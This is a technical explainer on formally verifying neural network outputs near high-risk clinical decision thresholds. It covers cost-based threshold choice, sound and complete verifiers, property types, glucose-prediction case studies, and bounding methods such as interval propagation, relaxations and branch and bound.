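# Formal guarantees for neural network outputs near high-risk decision thresholds

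## Decision thresholds and what it means to verify a network

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its outputs have a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long used such proofs for hardware and security protocols (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023, *When to Trust AI*), and researchers began applying the methods to neural networks in earnest around 2017. The methods have an obvious use in medicine, where many models turn a patient's data into a single number, such as a risk score or a dose, and crossing a fixed threshold triggers an alarm, a specialist referral or a treatment. For a patient whose number is close to the threshold, a small error in one laboratory reading can change whether that action is taken.

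### The threshold and the costs behind it

The model takes a patient's data, x, and computes a score, f(x). The recommended action changes at the decision threshold, t, so the alarm sounds only if f(x) is at or above t. The margin is the distance between f(x) and t. If t is 0.10, a patient who scores 0.13 has a margin of 0.03.

Where t should lie depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a missed case, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose also that the score is a calibrated probability p, meaning that of every 100 patients who score 0.30, about 30 turn out to have the disease. Sounding the alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, because the patient is healthy with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × m. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × a < p × m, and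 solving for p puts the threshold at

t = a / (a + m).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule by setting the two expected costs equal. Physicians know a closely related rule as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes it in terms of benefit, with treatment recommended when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. If a missed case is nine times as costly as a false alarm, t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the alarm should sound even for a patient who has an 85% chance of being healthy. For the same reason, in Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

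In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer and 5% for a needless operation. The figure is still 15% for a detected cancer, because treatment carries risks and does not save everyone, so a miss adds only 80 percentage points. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The formula can also be used to find the relative harms that a given threshold implies. According to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, a suggested threshold of 0.075 for starting statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

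For many published models, developers instead test different cut-offs on validation data, from patients held back from training, and keep the one with the best statistics. A common criterion is the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) plus specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag) minus 1. *Explainable machine learning for predicting coronary heart disease risk* used this procedure to move a random-forest model's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, which improved precision but lowered sensitivity. *Prior-informed machine learning for clinically interpretable medical diagnosis* started from the Youden value and then lowered the threshold step by step to catch more cases.

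Wynants and colleagues argue that tuning of this kind still assigns relative harms to misses and false alarms, but hides them. Choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises the Youden index equals the prevalence of the disease. A condition that affects one patient in ten therefore gets a threshold of 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether the condition is a mild rash or sepsis. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* reports a Youden cut-off for its intensive-care model but does not propose it as a treatment threshold, because it ignores the unequal harms of delayed therapy and unnecessary antibiotics.

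The choice matters a good deal in practice. For ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues give these figures:

| Rule for choosing t | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of the outcomes | 6% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Fewest misclassified patients | 31% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Prevalence in the data | 41% | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Moving from the cost-based threshold to the one with the fewest errors, 31%, raises the share of missed cancers from 2% to 12%. Tuning a threshold this way calls for caution, because with equal costs the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated score would be 50%. Either ADNEX's probabilities were too low in these patients or chance in the sample shifted the optimum.

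People set the threshold t outside the network, and they change it. American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and a later national guideline raised it again. If a clinic lowers its threshold from 0.10 to 0.075, a proof that a patient's score stays below 0.10 no longer shows that the score is below the threshold, but a proof that it stays below 0.06 is enough for either threshold.

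### A network as a formula

A neural network is a long formula made of simple pieces. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result z. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer computes max(0, Wv + b), where v holds the previous layer's values, W the weights and b the constants. Training sets W and b, and they stay fixed afterward. A proof is possible because the verifier then has access to the entire formula.

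A cut-down version of a network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units, z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score is max(0, z₁ + 3z₂). For the input (0.5, 0.25), the hidden units are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.5. Within any region where no unit switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the inputs. Networks of useful size are difficult to verify because they have so many of these switches.

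A risk model usually ends with the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts the last sum, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. The sigmoid always rises with z, so a probability threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of about −2.20 on z. A verifier can therefore work with z and the converted threshold.

### The verification query and its three answers

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. For a patient near a threshold, the set might contain every input with potassium within 0.1 mmol/L and blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the recorded values, with all other data fixed. This set contains infinitely many inputs. The property might be that f(x) stays below 0.1.

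Many verifiers search for an input that violates the property. If they can show that none exists, they return "proved". If they find one, they return it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the verifier runs out of time or its analysis is too coarse to decide either way, it returns "unknown".

The small network above can produce all three. Let the input set be the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The highest score in the square is 6, at the corner (1, −1), so the property "the score never exceeds 7" is true, and "the score never exceeds 5" is false, with that corner as a counterexample. Suppose a quick verifier bounds each hidden unit separately. Neither unit can exceed 2, so the score cannot exceed 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units never reach 2 at the same input. It cannot establish that the score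 never exceeds 7, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

### What a test set leaves open

Test accuracy, by contrast, comes from running the model on a finite sample of patients and counting the correct answers, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves on the inputs between the sampled ones. In the small network, the inputs that score above 5 fill about 1.7% of the square, and 100 random test inputs would miss them all about one time in six. If the limit were raised to 5.9, the corner that scores above it would be a hundredth of that size, and 1,000 random tests would miss it about 84% of the time. Real models have dozens of inputs rather than two, and patients are not spread evenly over the possible values.

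Accuracy measures whether the decisions are right for actual patients, which a proof of this kind does not. For example, a network that gives everyone a score of zero would pass the query "the score never exceeds 5".

Research on neural network verification grew largely out of aircraft collision avoidance. The developers of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, were exploring 45 small ReLU networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that even that many trials could not rule out faults in a continuous network, and they built a verifier for networks of this type.

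One of their properties has the form that a clinical threshold needs. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. (In ACAS Xu, a low score marks the better action.) Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, with about 110 hours of computing, but their computation timed out on the other four. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 queries in the ACAS Xu set, with a limit of under two minutes for each query. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47.

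### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or refutes it. The quick verifier in the example above is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

Complete verification methods take longer to run. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran several methods from their toolbox on one ACAS Xu property across all 45 networks. Their exact method settled every case in 1,371 seconds, with 42 proofs and 3 refutations. A sound approximate method took 52 seconds, but it proved only 29 cases and left 16 unknown. The crudest method that proved anything took 3 seconds and proved 2 cases. When an approximate method can't prove the property, the toolbox tests random inputs for a counterexample, and if it finds none, the result remains "unknown".

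For a clinical threshold, soundness matters more than completeness because a false "proved" may lead someone to remove a safeguard, while an "unknown" leaves the hospital's situation unchanged. The competition's scoring also penalizes wrong answers much more than unknowns. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer deducts 150 points.

A tool whose method is sound on paper can still give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools in 2026. The overall winner had one such case and another tool had 955, many of them caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set and reports a property as proved when the sampled outputs stay within bounds. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. SobolBox made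 no mistakes on the ACAS Xu queries that it answered, but it received two penalties on a set of image-generating networks.

Rounding also causes problems, especially close to the threshold. Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Katz and colleagues also used floating-point arithmetic in their verifier, for speed, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. The same input can produce an output on either side of the limit, depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore re-ran every counterexample on one reference system. If the output there fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earned full points but could not overturn another tool's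 proof. A clinic that acts at 0.1 can guard against rounding by asking for a proof of a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.099, provided that the gap is wider than any rounding error in the deployed system.

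## Properties that can be stated about a model near a threshold

Six kinds of property matter most near a threshold. In the table, S is the input set, x is a reference patient, f is a risk score and g is a recommended dose.

| Property | Formula | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided bound | f(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in S | A patient with sepsis sets off the alarm despite any error within the monitor's tolerance |
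| No change of decision | f(x′) ≥ t exactly when f(x) ≥ t, for every x′ in S | Measuring the patient again doesn't switch the alarm on or off |
| Targeted robustness | class(x′) ≠ c for every x′ in S | Measurement error never moves an "immediate" triage patient to "routine" |
| Cap on an output | g(x′) ≤ D for every x′ in S | The recommended dose never exceeds D |
| Monotonicity | f(x′) ≥ f(x) for all x, x′ in S that differ only in feature i, with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ | Other things equal, a higher lactate never lowers the risk |
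| Limit on the rate of change | f(x′) and f(x) differ by at most L × (distance from x to x′), for all x, x′ in S | A small change in lactate cannot move the score far |

The no-change property is local robustness. Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model* describes it through δ, the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. A verifier can search for δ or prove that no change smaller than a given size alters the decision. No useful model has this property for every possible patient, because some patients score almost exactly t, so researchers often restrict it to inputs on which the model is confident. The paper also describes a version that varies one input at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. This suits clinical data, where often only one direction of error is dangerous. For example, a falsely high blood pressure reading can hide shock,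 while a falsely low one prompts a second check.

With a single threshold, there are only two decisions, so targeted robustness amounts to a one-sided bound. It becomes a separate property when a model has three or more classes. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that sorts drivers' reaction times into fast, medium and slow. A verifier might prove that this network never classifies a fast input as slow. Under the triage property in the table, an error may still move a patient from "immediate" to "urgent".

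An upper limit on the output usually applies to every patient the system might be used for, rather than only to those similar to a given patient. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a system that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, adds a lower limit of zero. The network's design already ensures that the output is never negative, but this must be stated explicitly for the proof about the whole system.

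A limit on how fast the score can change with an input can be used to calculate how much error in that input a decision can tolerate. If the score changes by at most 0.1 for each 1 mmol/L of potassium, a patient whose score is 0.03 from the threshold keeps the same decision for any potassium error below 0.3 mmol/L. The limit only has to be proved once for all patients, but it has to hold where the score is steepest, so most patients get a smaller tolerance than an individual check would give.

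A monotonicity property needs a carefully chosen input range. Many vital signs are dangerous when either too low or too high, so a good model should give a patient with a pulse of 30 a higher risk than one with a pulse of 70. The property "a faster pulse never lowers the risk" makes sense only from the normal range upward.

### Why unequal costs favour one-sided properties

Suppose again that a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Under the no-change property, a measurement error must neither silence the alarm for a sick patient nor set it off for a healthy one, so a network can fail the property even if the only result is a few extra false alarms. A one-sided bound requires only that a measurement error not silence the alarm for a sick patient.

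Whether to prove a lower or an upper bound on f depends on what the input set S represents. Before deployment, developers can take a sick patient whose true values they know and let S contain every reading that the monitor might report. The dangerous mistake is to score one of these readings below t, so they should try to prove that f(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in S.

Staff have only the recorded values, and S contains the true values that could have produced them. The serious mistake here is failing to flag a patient whose true values would have triggered the alarm. The useful property for each unflagged patient is therefore that f(x′) < t for every x′ in S. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, the recorded values score 0.08, and scores within S range from 0.06 to 0.11. The property fails, and staff can repeat the measurement or treat the patient as flagged. Flagging every such patient is more cautious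 than using the cost formula, which would weigh each possible true value by its probability.

### Sizing the input set from measurement error

The instrument's accuracy is the natural guide to the size of the set. In its 2020 guidance *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use*, the FDA asks manufacturers of home glucose meters sold in the United States to show that 95% of results fall within 15% of a laboratory measurement, and 99% within 20%, over the meter's whole range.

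The percentage applies to the laboratory value, c, not the reading, r. If 0.85c ≤ r ≤ 1.15c, then c lies between r / 1.15 and r / 0.85. A reading of 180 mg/dL, the usual upper limit of the target range for people with diabetes, therefore gives an input set from 157 to 212 mg/dL. Adding and subtracting 15% of the reading would give 153 to 207 mg/dL and leave out possible true values between 207 and 212.

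If a meter only just meets the FDA's criterion, the true value falls outside the 15% set for one reading in twenty. The 20% limit widens the set to 150–225 mg/dL, and the true value falls outside that for one reading in a hundred, or about 15 a year for someone who tests four times a day. The FDA also warns that most manufacturers' studies take place in idealized conditions and may overstate accuracy.

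Low readings need a separate calculation under the international standard, ISO 15197:2013. *Performance evaluation of three i‐SENS glucometers using arterial blood samples* gives the standard's allowed error as 15 mg/dL at concentrations below 100 mg/dL. Within that error, a reading of 70 mg/dL, the usual limit for hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), is consistent with true concentrations of 55 to 85 mg/dL, compared with 61 to 82 mg/dL under the American 15% rule. The FDA considers the ISO criteria insufficient, partly because of how they handle this low range.

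A model that uses several past readings needs an interval for each. The simplest input set lets all the readings vary independently within their intervals, so it includes histories in which the error swings from high to low every five minutes. Real errors often persist, since a patient's anaemia or medication can push every reading the same way. A proof over an oversized set is still valid, but a useful property may fail because of a counterexample that no patient could produce.

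### Checking and enforcing monotonicity in glucose models

Artificial pancreas systems measure glucose in people with type 1 diabetes and deliver insulin automatically. Some use a neural network to predict glucose and then choose a dose that keeps the prediction in range. If the network predicts that extra insulin raises glucose, the controller may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low. Commercial devices cannot counteract an overdose, so the patient has to take sugar.

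A network can learn this wrong relationship from accurate data. People take large doses of insulin just before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. Without reliable meal records, the network can learn to associate the rise with the insulin. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) looked for this fault in networks they had trained on patients' records from a clinical trial.

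The monotonicity check used two copies of the network because the property compares two inputs. Both copies received the same seven glucose and seven insulin values from the past half hour, except that one insulin value was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. The verifier then bounded the difference between the two copies' predictions of glucose an hour ahead. If the second prediction can never exceed the first, raising an insulin value by up to 0.1 units never raises predicted glucose. Larger increases can't raise it either, because they are sums of small ones.

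Kushner and colleagues limited the input set to plausible histories. Glucose had to lie between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by no more than 25 mg/dL in five minutes. The insulin value under test could be up to 5 units, and the others up to 0.1 units.

Three glucose-prediction networks of almost equal accuracy were checked, with 61% to 63% of predictions within 20% of the measured value. One was a standard network with two layers of eight units, and another handled glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. Both failed because extra insulin could raise predicted glucose, in the worst cases by about 25 mg/dL for 0.1 units.

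The first published counterexample had a zigzag glucose history that is rare in patients. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 10,800 real glucose histories, varying only the insulin, and found violations of nearly the same size. In one of these, the patient's glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL, and raising an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

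The remaining network had the same split first layer, but weights leaving the insulin inputs could not be positive, and weights in the later layers could not be negative. If a training step gave one of these weights the wrong sign, the program reset it to zero. Since a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, these limits meant that more insulin could only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged, and the network passed the check.

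A network that ignored insulin would also satisfy the monotonicity property. Kushner and colleagues found that the monotone network responded less to insulin than the other two networks. If it responds less than the patient does, a controller that relies on it could give too much insulin.

Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking monotonicity in a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as is checking a bound on the output. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Wurm therefore considers it reasonable to use designs that are monotone by construction, or to repair violations during training.

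He, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *vPALs*, used repair for networks that predict delays in computing clusters. Their program trains a network, runs a verifier, adds any counterexamples to the training data and repeats. It stops when the verifier finds no violation or the permitted number of rounds runs out, so it may not succeed. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) instead puts a wrapper around the network that forces its outputs to obey known constraints, which increases error by a bounded amount. Its cases include an artificial pancreas.

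Some models have a structure that makes them faster to check. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a model of ground movement in earthquakes that adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees. Comparing two inputs directly took 480 seconds. The researchers instead checked each tree separately, because the sum cannot fall if no tree's output falls.

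### A glucose network that passed its tests and failed its properties

In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) tried to prove a wider set of physiological properties. Their network had 36 inputs: glucose, insulin and meals at twelve five-minute steps. Layers of 8, 8 and 6 units produced six predictions covering the next 30 minutes. The training data came from 20 simulated patients. On held-out data, the network's root-mean-square error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12 they took from earlier work.

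The researchers then wrote physiological requirements as formulas. Consecutive glucose values should differ by no more than 40 mg/dL. After a large enough meal, at least one prediction should exceed a stated level, and after enough insulin, at least one should fall below a second stated level. When they let each input range from its lowest to its highest value in the data, every property they checked failed.

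The low average error is weak evidence of accuracy for unusual patients, because 99.75% of the data samples had glucose in the normal range. Some of the failures may also be due to how the properties are written. A meal cannot raise every patient's glucose above the same level within half an hour, and a patient who starts at 60 mg/dL may stay well below it. Even a perfect model could therefore fail a property that requires this over the full range of starting values. Kushner and colleagues' property avoids this problem by comparing two predictions for the same patient.

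Two of the other requirements, one about the delay before insulin acts and one about when it peaks in the blood, have the same formula. It requires predicted glucose to stay outside the normal range for 25 minutes after a dose of insulin and to be inside it at 30 minutes, which is not generally true of patients.

Bagheri and colleagues next narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial until some properties held. They also checked a larger network, with 128 and 64 units in its first two layers. In the insulin and meal properties below, one dose or meal has a fixed size and the remaining doses and meals are constant. They published these results as a selection from their experiments:

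| Property (mg/dL) | Glucose inputs (mg/dL) | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive values differ by at most 20 | 130–180 | Holds | Holds |
| Consecutive values differ by at most 20 | 109–180 | Holds | Holds, after 16 days |
| Insulin at first step: last prediction at most 230 | 212–230 | Fails | Holds |
| Insulin at last step: last prediction at most 230 | 211–220 | Holds | Holds |
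| Insulin at last step: last prediction below 220 | 212–222 | Holds | Fails |
| Meal at last step: last prediction above 210 | 180 only | Fails | Holds |
| Meal at last step: last prediction above 200 | 180 only | Holds | Holds |
| Meal at last step: last prediction above 200 | 180–183 | Fails | Holds |

For the smaller network, the proof that a meal takes glucose above 200 holds when all twelve glucose inputs are exactly 180. It fails when they can vary between 180 and 183, although the true value could be anywhere from 157 to 212 when a home meter reads 180. The two networks give different results in four of the eight checks. A proof for one network therefore does not establish the same property for another, and a manufacturer that retrains a model has to run the verifier again.

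The 16-day proof is a poor guide to how long verification takes today, because verifiers have become much faster, as the ACAS Xu results show. The mismatch between test error and physiological behaviour has lasted longer than the slow verification times.

In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) tried to reduce glucose forecasts that respond in the wrong direction to insulin or carbohydrate. They trained a forecasting network alongside a simple physiological model and penalized disagreement between the two. In test data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, the median share of forecasts that fell or stayed level was 85% when they added insulin at high glucose, and the median share that rose or stayed level was 100% when they added carbohydrate at low glucose. The physiological model has the correct signs built in, but it only guides the training. The neural network makes the final forecast,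 which is not guaranteed to respond in the correct direction.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) instead proves a guarantee about the controller, which is an explicit formula. The proof covers glucose levels for every patient whose physiology falls within a stated range, and it does not depend on what a neural network has learned about insulin.

### Tuning a property until it passes

Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that they tightened ranges and thresholds to make success more likely. With a sound verifier, a property proved after fifty failed attempts is just as true as one proved on the first, whereas testing many hypotheses in a statistical study and reporting only the successes produces false positives.

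Tuning the input set weakens the connection between the proof and the clinical question, because a clinic needs to know how the network behaves on every value a patient might have, not only on those where it happens to behave well. The wider of the two rate-of-change proofs covers glucose from 109 to 180 mg/dL, which excludes hypoglycemia. Kushner and colleagues found larger violations in their networks at low and normal glucose than at high glucose, and a mistaken insulin dose is most dangerous when glucose is low.

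Extrapolating from a proof is unsafe when researchers shrank the input range until the verifier reported success, because the values just outside that range may include the ones that made the previous attempt fail. If a clinician fixed the range in advance and the proof succeeded, the network may well behave properly a little beyond it. Readers can tell these situations apart only if the failed attempts are published along with the successes.

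Searching for a range is legitimate when the range itself is the result. Grese and Pasareanu describe using a verifier to find how far from the centre of a cluster of similar inputs a decision stays the same. Engineers can then use the proven regions as runtime checks. For example, a glucose controller could rely on the network inside such a region and switch to a simpler rule outside it.

Comparing the region with the measurement error shows whether it is large enough. If a reading of 180 could represent any value from 157 to 212, but the property holds only at exactly 180, the device would have to use the simpler rule for that reading, even though the proof is correct.

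## How a verifier bounds a network's output

To prove that a score stays at or above a threshold, most verifiers calculate a value that the score cannot fall below anywhere in the input set. If this lower bound is at or above the threshold, the property is true. A sound method may place the bound below the true minimum but never above it. Methods differ mainly in how close the bound is to the true minimum and how long it takes to calculate.

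A network with one input is enough to compare them. Let x be a standardised laboratory reading that measurement error leaves uncertain between −1 and 1, and let the network have two hidden units and a score y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = 0.8 − h₁ + h₂

The score is 0.8 when x is negative. It falls to 0.3 as x rises from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5 it stays at 0.3, because the two hidden units rise together and cancel out. The true minimum is therefore 0.3. If the patient is sick, the alarm should sound for every possible x. It does with a threshold of 0 or 0.2, but not with a threshold of 0.35, since x = 0.7 gives a score of 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.3.

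### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation replaces each neuron's value with an interval and carries the intervals forward layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the low end of each interval with a positive weight and the high end of each interval with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest value. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

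In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second unit lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. These intervals give the score y a lower bound of 0.8 − 1 + 0 = −0.2 and an upper bound of 0.8 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.3. The true range is 0.3 to 0.8, so the intervals are too loose to prove even that y ≥ 0.

The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that intervals are exact for each sum in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. Later layers combine units that depend on the same inputs, and loose bounds on early units loosen the bounds on everything after them.

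Bounds from different sound methods can be combined, since all of them are true. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes a system that runs several incomplete verifiers in parallel. For each unit, it keeps only the overlap of their intervals before moving to the next layer.

### Replacing the ReLU with a triangle

A tighter bound must account for how the hidden units depend on the input. Let z be the input to a ReLU, h its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z. If u is at most 0, h is always 0, and if l is at least 0, h always equals z. In both cases the unit is stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and its graph between l and u bends at zero.

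The standard relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The true outputs lie on the two lower sides of the triangle, so the relaxation includes everything the network can produce. It also includes points the network can't produce, so the resulting bound may be too low. But because every constraint is linear, a linear-programming solver can find the lowest score efficiently.

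Both units in the example are unstable. The first lowers the score, so its upper limit matters: h₁ ≤ (x + 1) / 2. The second raises the score, so its lower limits matter: h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Together they give

y ≥ 0.8 − (x + 1) / 2 + max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.05. This proves that y ≥ 0 but not that y ≥ 0.2. The error of 0.25 comes entirely from the first unit. At x = 0.5 its true output is 0.5, but the triangle allows 0.75.

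Solving a linear program takes too long for the largest networks, so the fastest tools use linear bound propagation, which needs less computation. It replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then carries linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. For the second unit in the example, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the score, a slope of 1 gives −0.7, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.05, which matches the linear program's bound.

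α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step optimisation that also trains networks. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any step without losing soundness.

Semidefinite programming, a relaxation that takes more computation, also constrains products of the units' values and usually gives tighter bounds. One proof from either method is enough, so a verifier can try the faster method first. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits for which at most 48% of the images could be robust. A linear relaxation proved robustness for 14% of the images. Semidefinite programming alone took 156 minutes and proved 22%, partly because the solver often failed to converge. Running it only on the images the linear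 relaxation left undecided took 72 minutes in total and raised the proved share to 36%.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier can split the problem. It picks an unstable unit and considers the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. The unit is stable in each half, so the verifier no longer needs a triangle for it.

Splitting on h₁ in the example divides the input set at x = 0. For negative x, both hidden units are zero and the score is exactly 0.8. For x ≥ 0, h₁ = x, and the relaxation gives y ≥ 0.8 − x + max(0, x − 0.5), which is never below 0.3. The lower of the two results, 0.3, is a lower bound for the whole input set and equals the true minimum. One split therefore proves that y ≥ 0.2. More splitting cannot prove that y ≥ 0.35, because the claim is false, but the verifier can refute it by running the network at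 x = 0.7.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure, which keeps a queue of subproblems:

1. The queue starts with the whole problem.
2. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue and computes a lower bound on the score minus the threshold.
3. If the result is positive, that subproblem is finished. If it is negative, the verifier chooses an unstable unit and adds the two halves to the queue.
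4. If the queue is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

With a threshold of 0.2, the lower bound in the example starts at 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, and the method finishes after one split, with bounds of 0.6 and 0.1 on the two subproblems. The method is complete because it can split only a finite number of units. Once every unit is split, the network is linear within each subproblem, so a negative bound reflects a real violation.

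Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers and report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, depending on the network. In every network, at least 96.6% of the splits raised the bound or left it unchanged. The rest lowered it because the tool chooses new slopes after each split. Since splits rarely lowered the bound, the researchers fixed several units at once and skipped the subproblems in between, which cut the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

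A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a unit. This works well for ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 30 laboratory values into two ranges gives about a billion combinations.

### Why thresholds near the true minimum take more work

If the verifier uses only intervals and splits the range of x, it needs smaller pieces as the threshold t gets closer to the true score. For x between 0.5 and 1, the true score y is always 0.3. For a piece of that range with width w, the interval lower bound is 0.3 − w, so proving that y ≥ t requires pieces no wider than 0.3 − t.

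| Threshold | Distance below the true minimum | Pieces needed between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.29 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.299 | 0.001 | 500 |

At a threshold of exactly 0.3, no finite number of pieces is enough to prove the property, although it is true. The triangle relaxation needs only one split here because the network is small. In a larger network, many unstable units each add error, and the verifier has to keep splitting until their combined error is smaller than the distance between the threshold and the true minimum.

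Verification therefore takes the most work for patients whose worst possible score is only just on the safe side, who are also those for whom a proof would be most useful. A developer who reports only completed proofs may give too favourable a picture, because the queries that time out are more likely to involve small margins. Proving a slightly stricter limit to allow for rounding errors also reduces the available margin.

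### Exact encodings for solvers

Mixed-integer programming describes an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues use these constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), and h ≤ u × a.

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and zero when a = 0. A standard solver can then minimise the score, and in the example it returns exactly 0.3.

These solvers also use branch and bound. They begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the exact encoding back into the triangle. For h₁, where l = −1 and u = 1, the last two constraints become h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a and h₁ ≤ a. Adding them gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1) / 2, the upper edge of the triangle. The solver then branches, setting a to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other.

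The solver works faster when l and u are close to the unit's true range. *SART* (2026), which aims to reduce the number of 0–1 variables, gives a version that uses one constant, the larger of |l| and |u|, in both constraints. For h₂ that constant is 1.5. If a can take fractional values, these constraints allow h₂ to reach 1 at x = 1, where its true value is 0.5. Separate bounds limit h₂ to 0.5 at that point.

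To save time, Tjeng and colleagues calculate interval bounds first and use linear programming only for units that still appear unstable. They also calculate the bounds only for the small set of inputs around each image. On a digit classifier, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, and the median image needed no branching. Calculating the bounds for all valid images instead raised the average time to 58 seconds and the mean search tree size from about 2 nodes to 650. A small input set makes the property easier to satisfy and also speeds up verification, because fewer units can switch within it.

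Constraint solvers handle the same problem by searching for a counterexample. For the threshold of 0.2, the solver looks for an x between −1 and 1 with y < 0.2. The two units have four combinations of on and off, one of which is impossible because x cannot be both negative and above 0.5. The other three have minimum scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, so no counterexample exists and the property is true.

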